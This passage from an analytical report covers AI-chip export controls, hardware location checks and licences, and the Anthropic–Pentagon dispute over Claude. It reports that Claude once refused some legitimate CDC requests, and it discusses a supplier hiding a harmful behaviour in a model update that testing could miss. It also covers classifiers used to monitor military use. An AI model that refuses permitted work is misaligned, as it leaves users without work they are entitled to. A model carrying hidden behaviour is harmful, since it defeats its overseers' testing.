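Carroll opposes a large stockpile of chips, which would stand idle between crises and compete with commercial buyers. She would rather prepare to move classified work into commercial data centres in an emergency, with software to keep it separate from other customers' data. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines lend aircraft to the military. She admits that software controls are not foolproof, and foreign nationals may work in these buildings. She does not estimate how many chips the military lacks, so the size of the problem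 is unclear. Her plan would make the armed forces more dependent on the data centres' owners, who would gain bargaining power unless their contracts settled the terms in advance.

### Motors, magnets and batteries

Drone makers outside China, in turn, depend on Chinese parts. A small electric drone needs motors, batteries, a camera and a flight controller, and Chinese companies dominate the market for nearly all of these. The motors contain strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals that includes neodymium. China makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. Ukrainian companies have begun to build their own motors, but most still need Chinese magnets.

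Chinese trade restrictions have quickly disrupted American manufacturers. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan, and Skydio's battery supplier stopped deliveries. The company limited customers to one battery per drone and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks a shortage of magnets stopped production at a Ford car plant in Chicago.

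These shortages took effect far sooner than a ban on AI chips would, because a data centre can use the same accelerator for years. The hypothetical army that launches 200 four-motor drones a day needs 800 new motors daily, and its stock of finished drones lasts only 50 days.

Stockpiling could remove much of this weakness. If a small drone's four motors contain 25 grams of magnets in total, a million drones need 25 tonnes, while China produces well over 100,000 tonnes a year. Magnets keep for decades in a dry warehouse. Batteries are harder to store because they lose capacity even when unused, so an army would have to keep replacing the oldest ones. A country would have to buy its magnets before an embargo began, but it could then probably fight for a year or two without Chinese supplies of them.

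China's leverage has already affected American policy. Bresnick writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into seeking calmer relations over technology, and considers the looser rules on AI chips the most worrying part of that change. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the United States tightened its rules again in November 2026.

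### Delay, self-reliance and Taiwan

Bresnick defends export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time to prepare. Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Bresnick replies that China's leaders decided to do this more than a decade ago, and that pausing the controls would not persuade them to stop because they know the United States could cut them off at any time.

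Huang has said that the restrictions have not slowed China, and that the United States is better off when the world's AI runs on American technology. He has an obvious interest in selling chips. Still, a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia is likely to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to design a better chip.

The events of 2026 mostly support Bresnick on China's motives. The United States offered China H200 chips, but Beijing left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong and told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. This suggests that China would want its own chips even without an embargo. It also makes it harder to attribute all of China's chip shortage to American controls, since Beijing added to the shortage for part of the year.

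The effect on Taiwan is more worrying, because export controls reduce what China would lose in a war over the island. TSMC, which has most of its factories there, fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and a new plant takes two to four years to build. As long as Chinese companies depend on chips from those factories, China would lose computing power in such a war too, but it would lose less if those companies were already receiving fewer chips.

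In the example of the two countries, suppose that B gets its chips from Taiwan and production there stops after the second year. B's stock then shrinks by 9% a year, from 4 million to about 3 million in the fifth year. A's own plants bring its stock to 2.2 million by then. A would have 73% as much computing power as B, compared with 7% if Taiwan's factories had kept working.

This exaggerates the temptation. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, where it plans five more plants, and a war would probably cut China's factories off from foreign tools and materials. A government deciding whether to invade would also have to weigh much more serious consequences than a shortage of accelerators. But the controls make the American lead depend on factories about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, and the more that lead matters to China's military planners, the more reason they have to target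 those factories. Building plants elsewhere would reduce the danger, although American customers have already booked all the output of one planned Arizona plant whose construction had not begun by May 2026.

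## Proposals to build location checks and use limits into chips

Export controls do not stop the chips a buyer already has, and those may wear out very slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 96% would still work after ten years, although failures may become more common as the chips age. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want controls built into chips, so that someone could check on a chip or stop it after the sale.

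### Who holds the key

The main designs all use digital signatures. A signature needs two matching numbers: a private key that produces it and a public key that anyone can use to check it. Advanced AI chips already contain their own private keys, and the manufacturer certifies that each key belongs to a genuine chip.

In a location check, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves the chip and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Whoever runs the landmarks, probably the manufacturer or a government, learns roughly where the chip is but cannot change what it does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that reveals even less, in which the chip times the messages itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area.

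With a renewable licence, the licensor holds the private key and uses it to sign a message that permits a particular chip to run for a limited time. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, checks the signature. Without a valid licence the chip stops working, so the licensor can disable it by not renewing the licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out the simplest design that could work, intended mainly to make stolen and smuggled chips useless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such licences to remote off-switches and says they still need research.

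A signed report is a record of what the chip has computed, such as the number of operations and a digital fingerprint of the model, signed with the chip's own key. An inspector can compare the report with what the owner declared, but cannot use it to stop the computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether a chip can reliably prove which data it is processing. Nvidia's newest chips sign only measurements of their own firmware and settings, which a service run by Nvidia compares with the expected values. The comparison can show that nobody has tampered with the chip, but not whether its owner is training a chatbot or a missile seeker.

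### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its question, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most

300 km × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the distance to 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would still use 1,500 km, because part of the route might be a radio link, and radio waves cross air at almost the full speed of light. The real distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 1,200 km.

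Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the mainland is farther, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is in neither place. It could be in Malaysia, southern Vietnam or much of Indonesia. Using several landmarks can narrow this down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining their measurements by finding where the circles around them overlap, or by using past delays to work out the most likely region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but fairly imprecise. A chip in a data centre 150 km from a forbidden border would have to reply within one millisecond to show that it was not across the border, which requires a landmark very close to the data centre.

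A slow reply reveals less about the chip's location. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is at most 6,000 km away, and it might be in the next building with a bad connection. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip is in China.

Even a fast reply proves only that something with the chip's key answered. If someone has copied the key, the chip could be anywhere. A check can't locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so it would miss a theft during shipping. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that owners may manipulate network delays and that attackers may take over a landmark. They recommend using many landmarks and a central register of chips, and argue that a check is worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers get around it.

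A chip's location also does not show who is using it. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a loophole in which Chinese companies remotely use chips in foreign data centres. Those chips could all pass a location check.

Still, a signed reply is harder to fake than a serial number, because a dummy server could not produce one. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they replaced the servers they had shipped with dummies carrying copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

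### The Chip Security Act

Congressman Bill Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the US Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Later versions were looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, allowed several options, including timed messages and certification by an American company that it still controlled the chips. A late August text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year.

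The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro indictment. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. Months later, Avellar and Grunewald still quoted the stricter 2025 wording. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic inspections would qualify, but Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects that an owner can hide the evidence before a scheduled visit.

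In June Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The amendment (Huizenga, 2026) begins with a government study of which mechanisms would work and how to encourage companies to use them. Chow (2026) reported in July on the move to add it to the bill with two other measures aimed at China, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

By 4 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to the measure, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* therefore overstates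 the requirement when it says that chipmakers would have to track their chips' location.

If the one-year deadline remains, the department will have until about the end of 2027. The March text applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip that stays where it is would need no new mechanism, so even this law would mostly leave existing chips unchanged.

The same package contains the Match Act, which relies on an older form of dependence, the need for maintenance. Under the act, ASML would need American permission to service its restricted lithography machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing.

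### China's questions and Nvidia's software

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company responded within about a week, in English and Chinese.

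Nvidia's response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that its chips had any such functions and argued that they never should. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

No public evidence contradicts the denial, though outsiders cannot easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. China also has reason to worry about chips without hidden functions. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding location checks through a firmware update from the manufacturer, so a chip that has no such control when China buys it could gain one later if its owner installs the update.

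In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own program for estimating a chip's location from the delay in reaching the company's servers. Nvidia described the software as optional and said that it could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. This matched the distinction Nvidia had drawn in August between tools that customers control and traps in the hardware.

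Some customers can no longer refuse the tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, and stay in good standing with Nvidia. In November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to sign up for it to become official Nvidia partners, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November the company said it would require the software at some foreign data centres that specialise in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia still cannot use the software to turn off these customers' chips.

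Coverage is low so far. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* puts it at just over 100,000 chips. If each does the work of two H100s, they equal about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's. The signed integrity check works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, which excludes the H100 and H200 chips in the Texas smuggling case. The software does not support the older A100 at all, which Chinese military buyers often ask for. A smuggler would be unlikely to install the software anyway, but a chip that Nvidia sold and that never reports in would give investigators a lead.

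### Security, cost and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's staff had told him they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but the software it now requires makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

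Nvidia's warning about security is better founded, at least for licences. Someone who stole the licensor's private key could issue licences to anyone, and an attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop every chip when its current licence ran out. Location checks carry less risk, because signing a random number does not give anyone control over what the chip does. Software experts quoted by The Standard said that Nvidia could add the checks without weakening its chips' security.

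The direct costs would be small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about half a per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026.

Losing buyers' trust could cost far more. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents the benefit to Huawei as the strongest argument against sales bans. The same argument applies to tracking, because a chip that reports to an American server gives Chinese customers another reason to buy elsewhere. A design that reveals only whether a chip is in an allowed area might reassure a bank in Malaysia, but it would do little for a Chinese buyer worried about an off-switch, who would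 still have to trust the manufacturer that there isn't one.

### Off-switches in weapons

A licence could restrain an armed force much faster than an export ban. In the hypothetical case of the data centre that needs a week to prepare a cyberattack, the licensor could stop all renewals on the first day.

| Length of licence | Chips stopped after a week, if renewal dates are evenly spread | If the owner renewed every licence just before |
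|---|---|---|
| 1 day | all | all |
| 30 days | 23% | none |
| 90 days | 8% | none |
| 1 year | 2% | none |

Only the one-day licence would reliably stop the attack. But an army that accepted it would depend on the licensor to renew it every day, and an enemy could disarm the army by destroying or jamming the licensing service. A one-year licence is much safer for the army but gives the licensor almost no control over a short war.

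A government seems very unlikely to accept a rival's off-switch in its weapons or command systems on any of these terms. China questioned Nvidia merely because it suspected there was one in a chip meant for companies. The People's Liberation Army still seeks American chips, but its buyers might well lose interest if the chips had an off-switch. A close ally might accept more outside control. Many air forces already fly American fighter jets that need American parts and software, although a jet can usually fly for a while without new parts.

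Location checks are also a poor fit for military computers. A classified data centre with no outside connection cannot respond to a landmark server, and if it did, the reply could help an enemy find the building.

A government could also hold the licensing key to its own chips. Captured drones would then stop working when their licences ran out, and so would the AI systems of a unit that disobeyed orders. This would strengthen human control more directly than any foreign licence, but the control would belong to the government that owns the weapons. Licensing would not stop a drone during a 24-minute flight unless the licence expired before the flight ended.

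The proposed law would not cover the cheap Jetson computers in Russia's drones. The Senate version covers chips according to their export class. The U.S. Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text*, a companion measure, covers only chips with a performance score of at least 1,600 or very fast memory. The cheapest Jetson is too slow to be covered by either bill. Congress could lower the limits, and a licence, unlike a location check, would not need a radio link during the flight. But the manufacturer would have to keep renewing licences for huge numbers of ordinary robots and cameras, and Russian engineers could switch to a board that doesn't need a licence.

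### Verifying an agreement

Chips that report on themselves may be more useful for an agreement that both sides want. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that could later be used to monitor international agreements on AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, each could collect signed reports from its large data centres and let the other check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that sufficiently tamper-proof chips would make location checks unnecessary, since inspectors could trust the reports wherever the chips were.

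Both sides would have to trust the keys used to sign the reports. China could hardly rely on reports that only an American company can authenticate, so each country would need to examine the firmware and help run the system. The two governments could go further and require licences signed by both. Either could then shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, and the other would presumably retaliate. In a crisis, the country that depended less on its data centres would have a reason to refuse first. Signed reports don't create this incentive, so they are a better choice for rivals.

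Undeclared chips are the harder problem. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on known facilities. An agreement on chips would face the same difficulty with the millions already in use and any that a country made in secret.

For declared chips, inspectors have a simple method that needs no new hardware. They choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. If 5% of 10,000 chips are missing and inspectors ask for 50, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is about

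1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

If only 1% are missing, it falls to 39%, and inspectors would need to ask for about 230 chips to get back to 90%.

An agreement to restrict autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify this way. A limit of one million chip-hours would be about 17 times what Chang Guang needed for its satellite-image models, and the small recogniser in a drone needs far less than that. A signed report could accurately record the recogniser's training, but an inspector would still have to find out whether the pictures of petrol stations were for a map or a weapon.

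## When a supplier objects: Anthropic, the Pentagon and Starlink

Armies worry about off-switches in software as well as in chips. In March 2026 an official at the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) warned that the AI company Anthropic might disable or alter its model Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had refused to allow two uses of Claude, and the department had responded by banning the company from its supply chain. The court cases that followed produced unusually detailed evidence about what a supplier can do to software it has already delivered.

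### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the military allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

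In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. But Transformer reports that he thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and had offered to help make them more reliable.

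The department argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national-security needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is necessary.

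Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The department got up to six months to change over, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. American forces were still using Anthropic's model when the war on Iran began on 28 February, just after their government had called the company a risk to national security.

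### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page assessment of the risk. In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither. It hands a model to the department or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards. The installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government did not rebut this. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

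A supplier can still influence a model before handing it over, for instance by training it to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A trained refusal needs no connection to the company, so it would also work on a classified network. But the refusal is there from the first day, tests can reveal it, and the supplier cannot use it later to object to a particular operation.

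A supplier could also hide a harmful behaviour in a new version, which is what the department said it feared. Tests might miss this. If the behaviour appears in one request out of 100,000 and testers try 10,000 requests, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%.

The danger is real and applies to every company that sells such models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its competitors, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

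Finally, a supplier can refuse to provide the next version. The installed version would keep working, much as a chip does after an export ban, but would gradually fall behind newer models. Anthropic openly used only this option, and even then it refused only to sell on the department's terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with his description of the company as hostile. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepts this too in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed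 in the second case.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

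By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

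The Washington ruling makes objecting riskier for any supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic told the California court that the sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed agreement.

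Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. At the start of December, the Washington ruling still allowed the department to keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider ban across federal agencies.

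### Seven months to replace Claude

The department missed Hegseth's six-month deadline in late August. According to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*, the department's chief AI officer had said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin phasing Claude out. Claude was then the only large language model on the department's classified networks, and engineers were still preparing others.

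Much of the delay came from the software around the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes the head of a security company, who estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff did Claude's work by hand in Excel, and others put off the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

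Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using all Anthropic products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael's account and the BBC's could both be true if the remaining work was outside Maven.

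The replacement took about 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, even though rival companies were eager to help and the old model was still running. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off on the first day, the military would have started the war without a language model on its classified networks, and would probably have lacked one for at least a month. Its aircraft and missiles would still have worked, but analysts would have sorted through intelligence more slowly.

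Michael now says relying on one model was a mistake. He said soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in showing that the change had gone well. By May the department had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. If the department can switch between several models, the next company that objects will have much less bargaining power.

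OpenAI signed its own deal within hours of the ban. Its published terms also forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it will enforce this partly by keeping the models in data centres and running classifiers, programs that check how people use them. Transformer cites a source who doubted that classifiers could tell whether a person had reviewed a strike, or that OpenAI could use them to block anything the government considered legal. A supplier that runs its model in the cloud has more technical control than Anthropic had over an installed copy. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

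### Claude in Maven, and the school in Minab

Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage, among other things. Claude and other language models then processed the data and helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which summarises the BBC's reporting. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and said that people made the final decisions.

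How meaningful those decisions were depends on how much time people had to make them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Nobody has published how many officers made the final checks. If 20 had shared them equally and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, or about seven minutes if there were only five officers.

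One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

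These explanations can overlap. An old record might list a school as a military building, software might repeat the error in a summary, and an officer might approve the strike without checking further. But no public evidence shows that Claude handled this target, and an analyst with an outdated map could have made the same mistake without any AI. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June he did not know whether Claude had played a part. That is plausible, because Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to Claude. For the same reason, the company could not have used its contract to prevent the strike or find out what went wrong.

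Anthropic's two limits would not have kept Claude from helping an officer choose targets in Iran. One protects Americans from mass surveillance, and the other concerns weapons that kill without human involvement. According to the California court, an Anthropic executive once questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

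### Starlink, where the supplier runs the network

SpaceX has far more direct control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, than Anthropic has over an installed copy of Claude. A terminal is useless without the satellites, and SpaceX decides which terminals may connect and where.

In 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards Russian warships in Crimea. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the drones lost their connection on the way and washed ashore because SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. Musk later said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut existing coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in the autumn of 2022, and that troops lost contact with one another and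 surveillance drones went dark. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In February 2026 the same power worked in Ukraine's favour. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen and mounted some on attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others in Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, the ministry's radio adviser, said that Russian command had collapsed along the front and that assaults had stopped in many places. He may have exaggerated, but Russian military bloggers also complained of serious disruption. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not yet registered their terminals. The block had no end date, so the disruption lasted until Russian units could set up radio relays, cables or other satellite links.

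| What the supplier does | Claude installed on a classified network | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to provide anything new | The present model keeps working but falls behind | Existing coverage continues, but new areas have none |
| Tries to stop the present service | Impossible, on the undisputed evidence | Terminals lose their connection at once |
| Singles out certain users or uses | Only through refusals trained in before delivery | Possible by terminal and by area |

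Of the cases so far, the Starlink block comes closest to meeting all four conditions of the argument from dependence. Russian units needed the service, a company supplied it, the company could withhold it, and the effect came soon enough to matter. But the block affected communications and remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons. A Molniya drone that finds its own target does not need a Starlink terminal, so cutting the link gives an army another reason to build such drones.

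### Safeguard or interference

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military cannot do without, because commanders then cannot be sure it will work when they need it.

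Anthropic's supporters answer that the company knows better than its customers where its model fails. If Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, a warning from its maker is worth having even if no law forbids that use. The law may also be out of date, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the former officials who urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

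Whether a supplier's objection amounts to a veto depends largely on when the supplier raises it. A limit stated before the sale is hard to call a veto, because the government can buy elsewhere, as the department did. Musk's decision about Crimea was closer to one, since Ukraine found out too late to use anything else. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted a similar role. He said its leaders stated in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations. Still, having to call a company during a missile attack would be a poor arrangement, and the department's complaint seems fair on this point.

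As a safeguard, a company's refusal lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and voters did not choose the remaining two and could not stop Anthropic from dropping them. A rival can also agree to what the first company refused. But the dispute gave the public a rare look at how the department wanted to use AI, and Congress could turn such limits into law if it wanted them to last.

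### Countries that rent

The United States could replace Claude with other American models, but most countries have no such choice. Gupta writes that about 90% of India's computing power for AI runs on American servers, and compares this to the problem India has with its French-made Rafale fighter jets. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to make any substantial change, including adding its own weapons.

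The supplier's home government may matter more than the supplier. During the war on Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely at the White House's request. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the state's security services. Anthropic could challenge its own government in court, and won once, but a foreign army that lost access to an American model would have no comparable right.

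Gupta also warns of a "soft" kill switch, by which a supplier slows its service or quietly substitutes a weaker model. She gives the example of a 200-millisecond delay. That could matter to a system that shoots down missiles, but an officer reading a one-page report would never notice it. A weaker model would be a more serious problem for the officer, because its mistakes might look like ordinary ones.

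A country can avoid some of this by running an openly available model on its own computers. No one abroad could then switch the model off, and the country could keep several versions in reserve. It would still depend on foreign companies for new chips, and on its own technicians to do what the cloud provider used to do. Gupta proposes that contracts forbid suppliers to withdraw service during a war. Such a clause would protect a country if a supplier's chief executive changed his mind, but probably not if the supplier's government ordered the company to break the contract.

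A guarantee of service would not always be good for peace, either. A country that relies on a foreign cloud service for its targeting has a reason not to start a war that the supplier's government opposes, and a guarantee would remove that restraint. Without one, however, the threat of a cut-off could hasten an attack, just as an embargo on drone supplies could.

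## Data centres as military targets and the proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country can also lose a foreign cloud service if an enemy bombs the data centre it runs in. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war on Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. A year earlier, three American authors had argued that the threat of such attacks could stop any great power from using AI to dominate the others.

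### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

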